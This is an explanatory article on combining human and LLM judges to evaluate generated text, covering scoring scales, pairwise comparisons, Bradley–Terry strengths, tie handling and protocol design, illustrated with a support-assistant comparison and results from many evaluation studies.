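# Combining human and LLM judges: scoring and pairwise comparison of generated outputs

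## Judges, scores and comparisons

Many tasks given to language models have no answer key. A summary, a story or a reply to an angry customer can be good in several ways, so a program cannot grade it by matching it against one correct text. Evaluators instead use a judge to grade an *output* (one generated text or other product) or pick the better of two. The judge can be a person or a language model with the right prompt, which is called a *model judge* (also known in the literature as LLM-as-a-judge).

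For example, a company might run a support assistant, system A, and have built a possible replacement, system B. A *system* here is a model together with its prompt and settings. Both systems answer the same 1,000 customer questions. The support staff can recognize a good reply, but they only have time to read about 100 pairs of replies. A model judge can read all 1,000 pairs. The company wants a single answer about which system is better, but it has two sets of judgments that differ in size and in how much it should trust them.

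Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five model judges compare the response pairs from 4,000 "battles" on Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a request to two anonymous systems and vote for the better response. The judges agreed poorly with the users on single battles. The median Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.22. Han and Kim then ranked the nine systems by each judge's verdicts. The rankings from Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were close to the users' ranking, with a Kendall's tau (a rank correlation with a maximum of 1) of 0.89. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 0.67, and GPT-6 Luna only 0.17.

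### The formats

In *scoring*, the judge sees one output and grades it, for instance from 1 to 5 or from 0 to 100, or awards points against a *rubric*, a list of written criteria. Scoring is also called direct assessment, absolute scoring or pointwise judging. In *pairwise comparison*, the judge sees two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one. A *ranking* is an ordering of outputs or systems. A judge can produce a ranking directly, for instance by sorting five outputs from best to worst, or an evaluator can compute one from scores or comparisons.

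Some comparison protocols also let the judge declare a *tie*, so a system's *win rate* depends on how ties are counted. Suppose system B wins 50 of 100 comparisons, loses 30 and ties 20. Its win rate is 60% if each tie counts as half a win, as in Han and Kim's study, 62.5% if ties are dropped, and 50% if only outright wins count. The choice matters more when judges differ in how often they tie. Han and Kim showed each pair in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts did not pick the same system. Under that rule, Opus 5.5 tied on 11.6% of battles and GPT-6 Luna on 22.1%.

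A judge that is often wrong about single outputs or pairs can still reach the right conclusion about which system is better, if its errors don't favour one system. If people prefer system A's reply on 70 of 100 prompts, for example, a model judge might agree with them on only 60. When its 40 errors are spread proportionally, over 28 of the 70 prompts where people prefer A and 12 of the other 30, A still wins 54 to 46. When all 40 fall on prompts where people prefer A, agreement is still 60%, but A loses 30 to 70.

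A fairly high correlation between system rankings is weak evidence that a judge's individual labels are accurate. Research on search engines, where judges label documents as relevant or not, provides an extreme example. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) includes a baseline that assumes documents are irrelevant. Its labels agreed with human labels less often than expected by chance (a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.34), yet the ranking of search systems based on them correlated at 0.70 with the ranking from full human labels. The test kept an initial 256 human judgements, which presumably account for some of that correlation.

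### Averaging scores

The usual way to rank systems is by the average score of their outputs. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) uses utility theory, the economics of preferences, to show that this method makes several implicit assumptions.

One assumption behind averaging scores is that the steps of the scale are equal. A mean gives the move from 1 to 2 the same weight as the move from 4 to 5, although a judge may use 1 for "unusable" and the other four grades for degrees of acceptable. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite a survey in which 31 of 38 papers with such scales treated the steps as equal, and only one of those 31 gave a reason.

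Even with equal steps, coarse grades can reverse a preference. Suppose a judge senses quality as a decimal from 0 to 5 and rounds up to a whole-number grade. System X produces outputs worth 1.9 and 3.9, and system Y produces outputs worth 2.1 and 3.1. X is better on average, 2.9 against 2.6. But X's grades are 2 and 4, and Y's are 3 and 4, so Y has the higher average grade, 3.5 against 3. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that such rounding can flip the order only when the true gap is at most one step of the scale. A new system is often only slightly better than the old one, so the gap between them may be small enough for this to happen.

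Judges may also use the scale differently, which can distort the mean. On a 100-point scale, one judge may score between 0 and 10 while another scores between 90 and 100. This difference in leniency cancels out if both score every system's outputs, but a difference in spread does not. Suppose a member of the support staff gives A a 6 and B a 5, while a model judge gives A a 3 and B an 8. The means are 4.5 and 6.5, and B wins because the model judge's scores are further apart, whether or not it has better reasons for its preference.

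A common fix is to standardise each judge's scores by subtracting that judge's mean and dividing by the standard deviation. This removes differences in leniency and spread if the judges saw comparable outputs, but it doesn't correct unequal steps between points on the scale. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend continuous scales, with a best and a worst reference text to define the ends. Such references can be found for translation but mostly not for story writing, because good stories vary too much.

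They also had ninety crowdworkers read stories written by four sizes of GPT-3 and by people, for five prompts each. They expected workers to prefer each larger model to the next smaller one (three pairs), to prefer people to the smallest model, and to have no preference between people and the largest. Average scores on a 5-point scale showed two of these five results. All five appeared when the same workers estimated the percentage chance that one system was a better writer than another. The test assumes that the expected order is correct, which is reasonable. Because the workers gave these estimates for whole systems, the experiment is evidence against averaging 5-point scores, but not evidence for comparing outputs two at a time.

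### From comparisons to strengths

A comparison carries no grade, so the simplest summary is the win rate. Between two systems it is enough. With more systems it misleads as soon as they face different opponents, because a system that meets only weak rivals will win a lot. The standard remedy is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each system i one strength value s_i and ties the chance of winning to the difference between two strengths:

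P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

Equal strengths give a 50% win rate. A win rate p corresponds to a strength gap of ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds.

Suppose A beats B in 70% of comparisons and B beats C in 60%. The gap between A and B is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847, and the gap between B and C is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. Adding the gaps puts A 1.253 above C, so the formula predicts that A should beat C in 77.8% of comparisons, although nobody has compared the two. Multiplying the odds gives the same answer without logarithms, since 7 to 3 times 3 to 2 is 7 to 2, or 7 wins in 9.

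Only the differences between strengths are meaningful. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that adding the same constant to every strength changes no prediction, so the analyst fixes the zero point by convention. If C is set to 0, B has a strength of 0.405 and A has a strength of 1.253. A fourth system, D, has been compared only with C and won 70% of the time. D's raw win rate equals A's, but its strength is 0.847, and the model predicts that A would beat D in 60% of comparisons.

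Real data rarely fit the model exactly. Suppose the evaluator does compare A with C, as often as the other two pairs, and A wins 70% instead of 77.8%. No set of strengths reproduces all three win rates. The analyst picks the strengths that make the observed results most probable, which are 0.993 for A, 0.283 for B and 0 for C. They imply win rates of 67% for A over B, 57% for B over C and 73% for A over C, each three points from the observed rate. With n systems, the model describes n(n − 1)/2 pairwise win rates using only n − 1 free numbers. It cannot represent cycles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

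The fit also requires a chain of comparisons connecting every system to every other, or there is no common scale. A system that never loses gets an infinite strength; Han and Kim avoided this by adding half an imaginary win in each direction for every pair. They also counted ties as half wins. Fang and colleagues list extensions, by Rao and Kupper (1967) and Davidson (1970), that treat a tie as a separate outcome with its own probability. Other extensions add terms for a judge's biases.

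Comparisons don't record how much better one output is than another, which scores are meant to capture, so a narrow win counts as much as a large one. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky note that people may prefer Y to X even if X wins more than half of the comparisons, because X sometimes fails catastrophically. For example, a support assistant that is slightly more polite than its rival on 60 questions but invents a refund policy on the other 40 has a win rate of 60%. Strengths estimated from comparisons also measure only relative quality, so the best of three bad systems still ranks first.

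### Where the formats came from

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a way to measure quality through comparisons in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. An observer who compares the same two specimens repeatedly does not always give the same answer, and Thurstone used that inconsistency to estimate how far apart the specimens are. If one handwriting specimen beats another 99% of the time, they are far apart, and if it wins 55% of the time, they are close. His examples also included children's drawings and English compositions, and his observers were not allowed to judge two specimens equal. Thurstone's simplest version uses the normal curve where Bradley and Terry use the logistic one, but the two give similar results. If A beats B in 70% of comparisons and B beats C in 60%, Thurstone's version predicts that A beats C in 78.2%, and the Bradley–Terry model predicts 77.8%. The mathematician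 Ernst Zermelo introduced what is now the Bradley–Terry model in 1929, calling the strength values "playing strengths", and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952.

Machine translation researchers tried both formats on a large scale at their 2016 conference, WMT. Researchers still ranked up to five translations of a sentence side by side, with ties allowed. The organisers split each five-way ranking into ten pairwise comparisons and scored the systems from these with TrueSkill, a relative of the Bradley–Terry model. Crowdworkers also scored single translations from 0 to 100, a method called direct assessment. One motive was fairness, since a translation ranked beside strong rivals could look worse than it was. Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues (2016), in *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)*, standardised each worker's scores and found that the two methods' system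 scores correlated at between 0.92 and 0.997 over seven language pairs. The highest correlation was for Czech to English, where one of the six systems was far worse than the rest, and an outlier like that raises a correlation.

Scoring also took less human time. Direct assessment took about 2.5 hours per system and relative ranking about 8, according to the organisers' slides, WMT's *Direct Assessment* (2016). Direct assessment became the official method in 2017, but comparisons were still used. For five language pairs that year, there were too few scores per sentence to average, so Bojar, Graham and Kamran (2017), in *Results of the WMT17 Metrics Shared Task*, converted the scores into comparisons, keeping a pair of translations only if their scores differed by more than 25 points. This left 3,227 of 8,140 pairs for English to German. An evaluator can always derive comparisons from scores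 in this way, but can't recover two scores from one comparison.

Model judges became widely used in 2023. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) described prompts for both scoring and pairwise comparison, and reported that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. This result gave the method credibility, but GPT-4 has long since been replaced, and raw agreement overstates how good a judge is because two judges who guess will often agree by chance. Norman and colleagues (2026) tested 21 model judges from nine providers and found that on MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' question set, correcting for chance lowered agreement by 33 to 41 percentage points.

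### What people and model judges offer

Human judgement is slow. The 2016 translation rankings took the equivalent of about 39 24-hour days of work, spread over 150 annotator accounts, to produce 32,499 five-way rankings, or a little under two minutes each. Han and Kim, by contrast, collected 50,000 verdicts from five model judges, and at most four per judge were unreadable. People can produce huge numbers of judgements if they get something out of it. Arena (2026), the company behind Chatbot Arena, reported more than 82 million votes from a service with over 10 million monthly users. But those users ask their own questions, so a company that wants people to judge responses to its 1,000 support tickets has to pay them.

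The format also affects how many judgments are needed. For two systems, one comparison per prompt replaces two scores, but for many outputs, comparing every pair takes more judgments than scoring each output. *Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge* (Fathullah and Gales, 2025) uses a dataset with 16 summaries of each article. Scoring the summaries of one article takes 16 calls to the model judge, and comparing every pair in both orders takes 240. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model can require only a fraction of the pairs.

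People still have more authority than model judges on what people prefer, because a human vote is a direct sample of those preferences and a model's verdict is only a prediction of them. Human votes are noisy. The researchers who ranked translations in 2016 agreed with one another at a mean kappa of only 0.36. Model verdicts can be biased in a consistent direction, and collecting more of them does not remove the bias. *Self-Preference of AI Judges* (Arena, 2026) reported that model judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do.

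It also matters which people a model judge is compared with. Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came closer to the preferences of Chatbot Arena users than the larger Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 did, but Han and Kim note that this measures closeness to those voters' preferences, not correctness. In the support case, the staff are the authority on whether a reply gets the refund policy right, and the customers on whether it helped, so the company has to choose which group its model judge should match.

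## Setting up one protocol for human and model judges

Once the company has decided whose judgement its model judge should match, it has to divide the work between people and the model. Both could judge every output, people could label a sample of the outputs the model judges, or the model could pass doubtful cases to people.

### Dividing the work

In *parallel panels*, every person and every model judge sees every output. The evaluator can then compare any two judges, and see whether a model judge differs from people more than people differ among themselves. This suits a small set of outputs, or a pilot to decide which model judge to use. On a large set, people cost too much. In *Beyond Prompts*, a study of translation judging, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) put the cost of one professional translator's pass over 10,000 translated segments at about $48,920, and GPT-5.4's at about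 $85. Their translators marked every error, taking a median of 14 minutes per segment. A quick preference vote by a person would therefore cost far less, but still much more than the model judge.

For the support assistant, the natural choice is to have a model judge compare all 1,000 pairs and have the staff label a random 100 of them. This *human-labelled sample* shows how often the model judge errs and in which direction, and the company can later use it to correct the overall result.

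*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users disagree with them, used this arrangement. A model judge labelled every response. An expert labelled 320 of them, drawn at random within groups so that every model, task and type of challenge appeared. A second expert labelled 100 of the 320 without seeing the other labels. On the hardest question, which had four possible answers, kappa was 0.52 between the model judge and the first expert and 0.54 between the two experts. The researchers concluded that much of the difficulty came from the question itself. But where the two experts agreed, the model judge gave their answer only 44.9% of the time, against 84% to 96% on the other questions, so the question's difficulty did not explain all of the judge's errors. Merging the four answers into two raised the figure to 85.2%.

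If each verdict has to be right, and not just the ranking of systems, the model judge can pass doubtful cases to people. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) used a model to determine the correct data from clinical trial documents and to rate its confidence in each decision. Experts reviewed the 40 decisions with the lowest confidence and upheld 35. They also upheld all 24 decisions picked at random from the rest.

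The random check is essential, because otherwise nobody looks at the model's confident errors. But 24 decisions is a small sample. If the model were wrong on one in ten of the remaining decisions, there would be an 8% chance that a random 24 contained no errors. The low-confidence cases can't make up for the small sample, since the evaluator picked them for being unusual.

Reviewers who see the model's verdict may just accept it. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (2026) cites an experiment by Schroeder and colleagues (2025) in which model suggestions shifted people's labels on subjective tasks. Testing a model against those labels makes it look more accurate than it is.

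*Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, shows how to avoid this. Its scoring pipeline, which checks records of what an agent did, flagged 27 problems that a plain model judge missed. Two people reviewed each case without knowing which method had flagged it. The researchers also mixed in control cases so the reviewers could not tell which cases were in dispute. The reviewers agreed with the pipeline on 25 of the 27.

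An evaluator can combine these arrangements. The company's staff could judge 70 random pairs and 30 doubtful ones, as long as the company estimates the model judge's error rates only from the random pairs.

It also makes sense to screen out bad model judges before people spend time on them. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), which evaluates a coach for dental hygiene students, does this in stages. Experts see a candidate judge only if its scores are usable, consistent with other judges' scores and free of detectable bias toward its own model family. Agreement with other model judges is a weak test, because models can share a bias, but checking it takes no expert time.

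### Instructions and context

If people and a model judge answer different questions, their disagreement is hard to interpret. Having people follow the model judge's procedure helps prevent this. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), three people scored 100 pairs of responses from 1 to 5, exactly as the model judge had. They did not know which condition each response came from, and the researchers shuffled the order. The people's kappas with the model judge were between 0.60 and 0.70, and their kappa with one another was 0.62.

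People and models can apply different standards even when they are given the same instructions. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), GPT-5.4 at first accepted 43% of the cases that people rejected, a true negative rate of 57%. The researchers then added one sentence asking for conservative judgements and otherwise kept the instructions given to people. Its kappa with the majority human judgement rose from 0.40 to 0.48, still well below the 0.72 that experts reached with each other. Adjusting a prompt this way is reasonable, but measuring the result requires fresh human labels, because labels that helped to choose the wording will make the model look better than it is.

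Popov and colleagues tested how closely a prompt should follow human guidelines. Professional translators marked the errors in English–Russian translations, and GPT-5.2 did the same task with different prompts. GPT-5.2 was scored by F1, which is high only when the judge finds most of the errors the translators marked and flags few others. It scored 31.2 with the full definitions from the guidelines and 34.2 with a short summary. Adding brief examples to the full definitions raised the score to 39.3. The short prompt scored 45.7 when it included two fully annotated translations as examples, about the same as one translator measured against the others (45.5).

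The quality of the examples mattered. When Popov and colleagues took examples from a public dataset with less careful annotations, the score fell from 39.3 to 37.0, so those examples were worse than none. Before starting, their human annotators had also gone through annotated cases together and discussed the difficult ones. A few well-chosen examples in the prompt are the closest equivalent for a model judge.

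Both kinds of judge also need the same context. The support staff may know the refund policy by heart, but the model judge has it only if the company puts it in the prompt. The number of outputs a judge sees at once also makes a difference. Popov and colleagues had judges annotate each translation separately, but sometimes showed them two translations of the same text side by side. Non-professional annotators identified the better translation in 68% of pairs when they saw both, against 65% when they saw one at a time. Gemini 3 Flash improved from 68% to 73.3% and GPT-5.4 from 67% to 68.3%, while Claude Opus 4.6 stayed at 65.7%. With 300 pairs, three percentage points is only nine pairs, so most of these gains are small. But an evaluator who shows people two outputs and the model judge one may give people an advantage.

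### System names and order

People who know which system produced an output may judge the system's reputation instead of the output. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) presented models to participants in different ways and found that the participants' evaluations reflected expectations more than performance. Three independent raters later scored the participants' work without seeing the model's name, how it had been presented, or the model judge's scores.

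Hiding names is less effective with model judges, which may favour their own family's style without seeing a label. The simplest precaution is to choose a judge from another family, as the UX study did when it used GPT-5.4 to judge the work of Claude 4.5 Sonnet. If the systems come from many families, the evaluator can instead compare model and human scores for each family. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, the model judge scored work done with GPT models 0.33 points higher than people did, and work done with Claude models 0.15 points higher. Only the difference between these two gaps, 0.18 points, affects the ranking, and it was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

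The order of outputs should be randomised separately for each judge, so that position and fatigue don't favour one system. People usually see each pair once, but a model judge is cheap enough to run on both orders, as in Han and Kim's study. Popov and colleagues found no significant effect when they reversed the order for their side-by-side judges, but order may still affect other judges or tasks.

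### Ties

People call ties fairly rarely. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median tie rate of 11.4% across pairs of systems on Chatbot Arena, and 21.1% for closely matched systems. Model judges can call ties much more often. In the data for *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026), people called ties on 14% to 18% of comparisons between arguments, while one of the twelve model judges did so on 63% to 74%, depending on the prompt. Larger models called fewer ties.

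The instructions can cause such ties. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) found that when two answers had the same content and only one displayed citations, GPT-5.5 picked the one with citations 85.8% of the time. The obvious remedy for this bias is to tell the judge to ignore citations. To see what else that instruction changes, they built 100 pairs in which both answers were correct, but the one with citations lacked a necessary reasoning step. Two people independently preferred the complete answer in 91 of the 100 pairs.

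Zhao and colleagues then tried five prompts of increasing strictness. With the fourth, which put correctness first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the complete answer in 71.5% of its decisions and DeepSeek V4-Flash in 79%, and both models called the rest ties. With the strictest prompt, which required ties, the rate at which GPT-5.5 chose the complete answer fell from 100% to 2%. That prompt was a stress test, but the fourth resembles instructions that evaluators use. The judges could still tell right answers from wrong ones, so a test with only clear-cut cases would have missed the problem.

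A tie is the correct answer when two outputs have the same content, so a high tie rate is not in itself a fault. On another 100 pairs with only slight differences, people declared ties on 96% and the model judges on 96% to 100%. Ties are a problem when people can see a difference and the model judge does not report it. Zhao and colleagues recovered 97% to 100% of the lost decisions by having the model rewrite both answers without citations, while keeping their reasoning, before comparing them. This cost more than five times as much as a single call.

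Another option is to forbid ties. *GenArena* (2026), which uses a Qwen3-VL model to judge generated images, reports that this raised accuracy from 54.9% to 83.9% on pairs where people saw a clear winner. Part of that gain is automatic, because a tie always counts as wrong on such pairs. Forbidding ties also guarantees an error on every pair that people consider equal.

The company could tell both its staff and the model judge to call a tie only if either reply would serve a customer equally well, and compare tie rates on the 100 shared pairs. It should be careful about recording a tie whenever the model judge picks a different reply after the order is switched, because that tie reflects inconsistency, while a staff member's tie means the replies seemed equally good.

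### Scale and output format

The choice of grading scale also affects how closely people and models agree. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six models score the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral 7B. The items came from six benchmarks, 25 from each, and the tasks ranged from rating the similarity of two sentences to grading summaries. The students used each scale in a separate session, about a week or more apart, to make them less likely to repeat scores from memory.

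Li and colleagues used an intraclass correlation, where 1 means identical scores, to compare the students' average score for each item with the models' average. The correlation was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10.

The lead of 0–5 over 0–100 is small and depends on the task. The 0–5 scale came first on four of the six benchmarks, but 0–100 did better for sentence similarity, and 0–10 did better for the chat responses in MT-Bench (0.570 against 0.517). The choice of model made a bigger difference than the choice of scale. On the 0–5 scale, agreement with the students was 0.816 for GPT-4o and 0.596 for Mistral 7B. For summaries and chat responses, the tasks most like judging support replies, agreement between the two groups stayed below 0.6 on every scale.

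Li and colleagues allowed fractions such as 3.5 on all three scales, so their result does not apply directly to whole-number grades. It is still a reasonable argument for starting with 0–5, and a stronger one for giving people and models the same scale. Converting scores afterwards does not fully remove the differences between scales. When the researchers mapped each model's scores to a common range, its scores from the three scales agreed at 0.95 on average for toxicity, but only at 0.74 for MT-Bench.

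Human and model judges may use the same scale but be asked for different outputs. The students entered one overall score per item, while for MT-Bench and the summaries, the models also scored four separate criteria. Agreement was weak on both benchmarks, and this difference may have contributed, though Li and colleagues did not test it. An evaluator can remove the difference by asking people and models to fill in the same fields.

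### Sorting first, then ranking

Steigerwald and Albrecht (2026) faced most of these choices in *From "Help" to Helpful*, a study with parallel panels of human and model judges. People who email online counselling services often use subject lines like "Help", which makes it hard for counsellors to see what is urgent. Eleven systems (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and nine versions of open-weight models) each wrote a subject line of up to six words for each of 23 German email threads, 253 lines in total. Counsellors had made up the threads because real ones are confidential. The judges were five counsellors and four OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 (o1-preview, o1, o3 and o4-mini). For each thread, every judge saw the emails and all eleven subject lines, without system names.

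Ordering eleven subject lines at once overwhelmed the counsellors, so Steigerwald and Albrecht split the task. The counsellors first sorted the lines into Good, Fair and Poor, and then ranked the lines within each tier, which typically held three or four. For an email about a daughter's self-harm, "Worried about self-harming daughter" is Good, "Question about teenage behaviour" is Fair and "Problem with Child" is Poor. Putting the three rankings end to end gives a full ranking from 1 to 11.

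The models followed a slightly different procedure. The researchers prompted them to order the lines by quality and fill the tiers from the top down, all in one answer. A model could therefore rank the lines first and then divide the ranking into tiers, whereas a counsellor ranked lines within tiers that were already fixed. If a model's answer was malformed, the researchers asked again, up to 20 times.

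| Pairs of judges | Tiers (mean Spearman correlation) | Ranks (mean Kendall's tau) |
|---|---|---|
| Two counsellors | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| A counsellor and a model | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Two models | 0.78 | 0.68 |

Counsellors apparently agreed with the models as well as they agreed with each other. The two columns use different measures, so they do not show that tiers produced more agreement than ranks. Ranking also separated GPT-4o from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which both received 73% Good ratings. GPT-4o had the better average rank, 3.21 against 3.46.

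These results come from only 137 of the 253 lines. On the full set, Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement among all the judges, was below 0.667, a common minimum. Steigerwald and Albrecht therefore kept only lines that at least six of the nine judges had put in the same tier. This selection itself raised alpha to 0.70, because it removed the lines that judges disagreed on.

The rule is especially unhelpful for comparing people with models. If all five counsellors rate a line Good and all four models rate it Poor, the largest group has only five votes and the line is dropped. The rule therefore excluded the clearest conflicts between counsellors and models before anyone measured how well the two groups agreed.

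The evidence that GPT-4o is better than GPT-3.5 Turbo is also weak. After filtering, GPT-4o had 15 lines left and GPT-3.5 Turbo had 11, not necessarily for the same emails. The two systems' average ranks differ by 0.25 places. If the average ranks of individual lines have a standard deviation of about 1.5 places, the standard error of that difference is about 0.6.

Across systems, the average rank and the share of Good ratings correlated at −0.97, which Steigerwald and Albrecht take to confirm that the two formats measure the same quality. But the design makes a strong correlation almost inevitable, as they partly acknowledge. If a judge puts four lines in Good, four in Fair and three in Poor, the Good lines must take ranks 1 to 4. The tiers then account for 89% of the variance in ranks, even if the judge orders the lines within each tier at random. A fair comparison of the formats would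 need separate sessions, like those in the grading-scale study.

The model judges may also favour systems from their own developer. All four come from OpenAI, as do the two best systems, which score 73% against 54% for the next best. These percentages combine the ratings of all nine judges. Recalculating them from the counsellors' ratings alone would show whether the lead depends on the model judges.

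Sorting before ranking is still a good way to make a long ranking manageable for people. Steigerwald and Albrecht recommend using tiers alone in most cases and adding ranks only when systems tie, which seems right because ranking takes extra work. The company has only two systems, so it doesn't need to do this, but it might if it were choosing among eight.

### What papers leave out

Readers can check a protocol like this only if the authors describe it, and many do not. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 papers from language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025 in which people judged long generated texts. It checked each paper for 20 details that other researchers would need to interpret or repeat the evaluation. The median paper gave seven, and none gave all 20.

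| Detail | Share of papers reporting it |
|---|---|
| Qualities that people judged | 98% |
| Number of outputs judged | 85% |
| Number of human judges | 77% |
| Instructions to the judges | 52% |
| Agreement between the judges | 46% |
| How the authors resolved disagreements | 30% |
| Code or picture of the judging interface | 28% |
| Standard errors or similar statistics | 10% |
| Calculation of the sample size needed | 0% |

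The true picture is probably worse, because Mei and colleagues gave credit for even incomplete information. Their labels are also inexact. In a test on five papers, they agreed on 81% of yes-or-no questions (kappa 0.51).

Without the instructions and the interface, a reader cannot tell whether people and a model judge did the same task. This problem is common because about half of the 284 papers also used model judges. A fifth of those used them to assess qualities that no person had judged. The 20 details cover only human judging, so authors who use both kinds of judge should also report the model judge's exact version, its full prompt, the order in which it received the outputs, and how they handled unreadable answers.

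Mei and colleagues argue that lack of space is no excuse, and offer a one-paragraph description of their own procedure as a template. They report 73% agreement on yes-or-no questions in that paragraph but 81% in their methods section.

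## Which format detects a difference in quality

A company comparing two versions of a support assistant usually expects a small difference, so it needs a format with high *sensitivity*, the ability to detect a real difference in quality. In most tests, pairwise comparisons are more sensitive than scores for both human and model judges. But comparisons also respond to differences that have little to do with quality, such as length or a confident tone, and these account for some of their measured advantage.

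### How scores hide differences

If a model judge grading from 1 to 5 gives 60% of replies a 5, 30% a 4 and 10% a 3, two random replies will tie 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). They would tie 20% of the time if the judge used all five grades equally often. Judges leave most of a finer scale unused, which limits how much a finer scale reduces ties. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored responses from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and 67% of pairs tied.

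Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, tested two model judges on outputs whose true order was known, so ties that hid a real difference could be identified. The outputs were 2,046 short texts, each describing what a simulated spacecraft did from some point onwards while a program was learning to land it. The simulator's reward gave the true order. Gemini 3.5 Flash and the weaker Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored each text from 0 to 10, compared texts in pairs, and ranked groups of texts with ties allowed. The table shows how often each format ordered a pair correctly, counting a tie as half right.

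| Judge | Scores | Rankings | Comparisons | Pairs with tied scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 64.3% | 65.2% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55.3% | 65.7% | 66.0% | 50% |

Flash was the better of the two judges at ranking but the worse at scoring. Yu attributes this to Flash's scores clustering at two values. Flash gave 731 texts a 9 and 274 a 0, together about half of all the texts. As a result, half of the pairs tied, compared with only 2.7% when Flash ranked the same texts.

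Ties don't explain the whole gap. Without the tied pairs, Flash's scores put about 61% of pairs in the right order, and its rankings about 66%. The remaining pairs should have been easier, since Flash had given them different scores. Seeing the texts side by side therefore seems to have led to better judgements as well as fewer ties.

When the true difference in quality was very small, scores, rankings and comparisons all performed close to chance. The advantage of comparisons came from pairs that clearly differed, where it was 10 to 15 percentage points.

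The low accuracy partly reflects a flaw in the reward. Both judges ranked pairs almost perfectly when one craft had crashed, but they agreed with the reward only 62% to 66% of the time when one craft had come to rest and the other had run out of time. In 76% of those timeouts, the craft was already standing still on both legs. The simulator gave no landing bonus because the engines were still firing slightly, a rule missing from the judges' instructions.

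The same pattern appears with images. *GenArena* had Qwen3-VL 8B score edited images from pairs with a known winner on a scale of 0 to 10. The better image got the higher score in only 58.3% of pairs. The two images tied in 23.5%, and the worse image scored higher in 18.2%.

Scores can also cluster near the top of the scale. In *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark in which models propose hypotheses, 95% to 98% of the rubric scores in scientific fields were at least 4 out of 5. The paper suggests that judges find it easier to pick a winner than to give a low score when a task has no single right answer. The two formats also ranked the systems differently, with a Kendall's tau between 0.52 and 0.82 depending on the field. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked in the top two by comparisons in IT operations, finance and social science, but not by scores in any of the three.

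*Before the Action* also reports that the spread between systems was 430 to 725 times narrower with scores than with comparisons. That ratio means very little, because it divides chess-style rating points by points on a 5-point scale. A gap of 0.1 between two average scores can be solid evidence of a difference in quality if the evaluator has collected enough scores. It is more interesting that the two formats ranked the systems differently, but this doesn't show which format is right.

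### Lawyers with rubrics and with comparisons

To test which format ranks outputs correctly, an evaluator needs outputs whose order of quality was set independently of both formats. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, built such an order into the outputs. They took 30 tasks from large law firms' work, such as explaining to a client which actions a merger agreement forbids before closing. Claude Opus 4.6 then did each task at three levels: intermediate, good and excellent. Only the system prompt changed between levels, asking for that degree of six qualities, including analytical depth, precision and completeness.

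The researchers deliberately kept the differences in quality modest. In a check, GPT-5.4 preferred the excellent output to the good one in 69 of 100 pairs, and the good one to the intermediate one in 67 of 100. Other ways of creating the quality levels produced preference rates of up to 90%, but might have made the comparisons too easy.

The judges were 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer received one output from each level. The lawyer either scored all three against a rubric that legal experts had written for that task, or compared them in all three pairs, with no ties allowed. The formats alternated from task to task, so no lawyer used both on the same task. The lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

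| | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that favoured the higher level (win rate) | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The rubrics look nearly useless by correlation, but the win rates from the same judgements show a moderate gap. This is partly because a rank correlation over three levels is very coarse. Without ties, it can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1 for each task, and swapping two neighbouring levels lowers it from 1 to 0.5.

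The other reason is that Yang and colleagues pooled the judgements of about 17 lawyers per task before they calculated the correlation. If each of 17 independent judgements is right 66.9% of the time, the majority is right about 93% of the time. At 54.2%, the majority is right only about 64% of the time, so a gap of 13 points grows to 29. This calculation is rough because the researchers averaged the rubric scores instead of taking a vote, but it is fairly close to the actual results. The pooled comparisons put 82 of 90 pairs of levels in the right order, and the pooled rubric scores put 51 in the right order.

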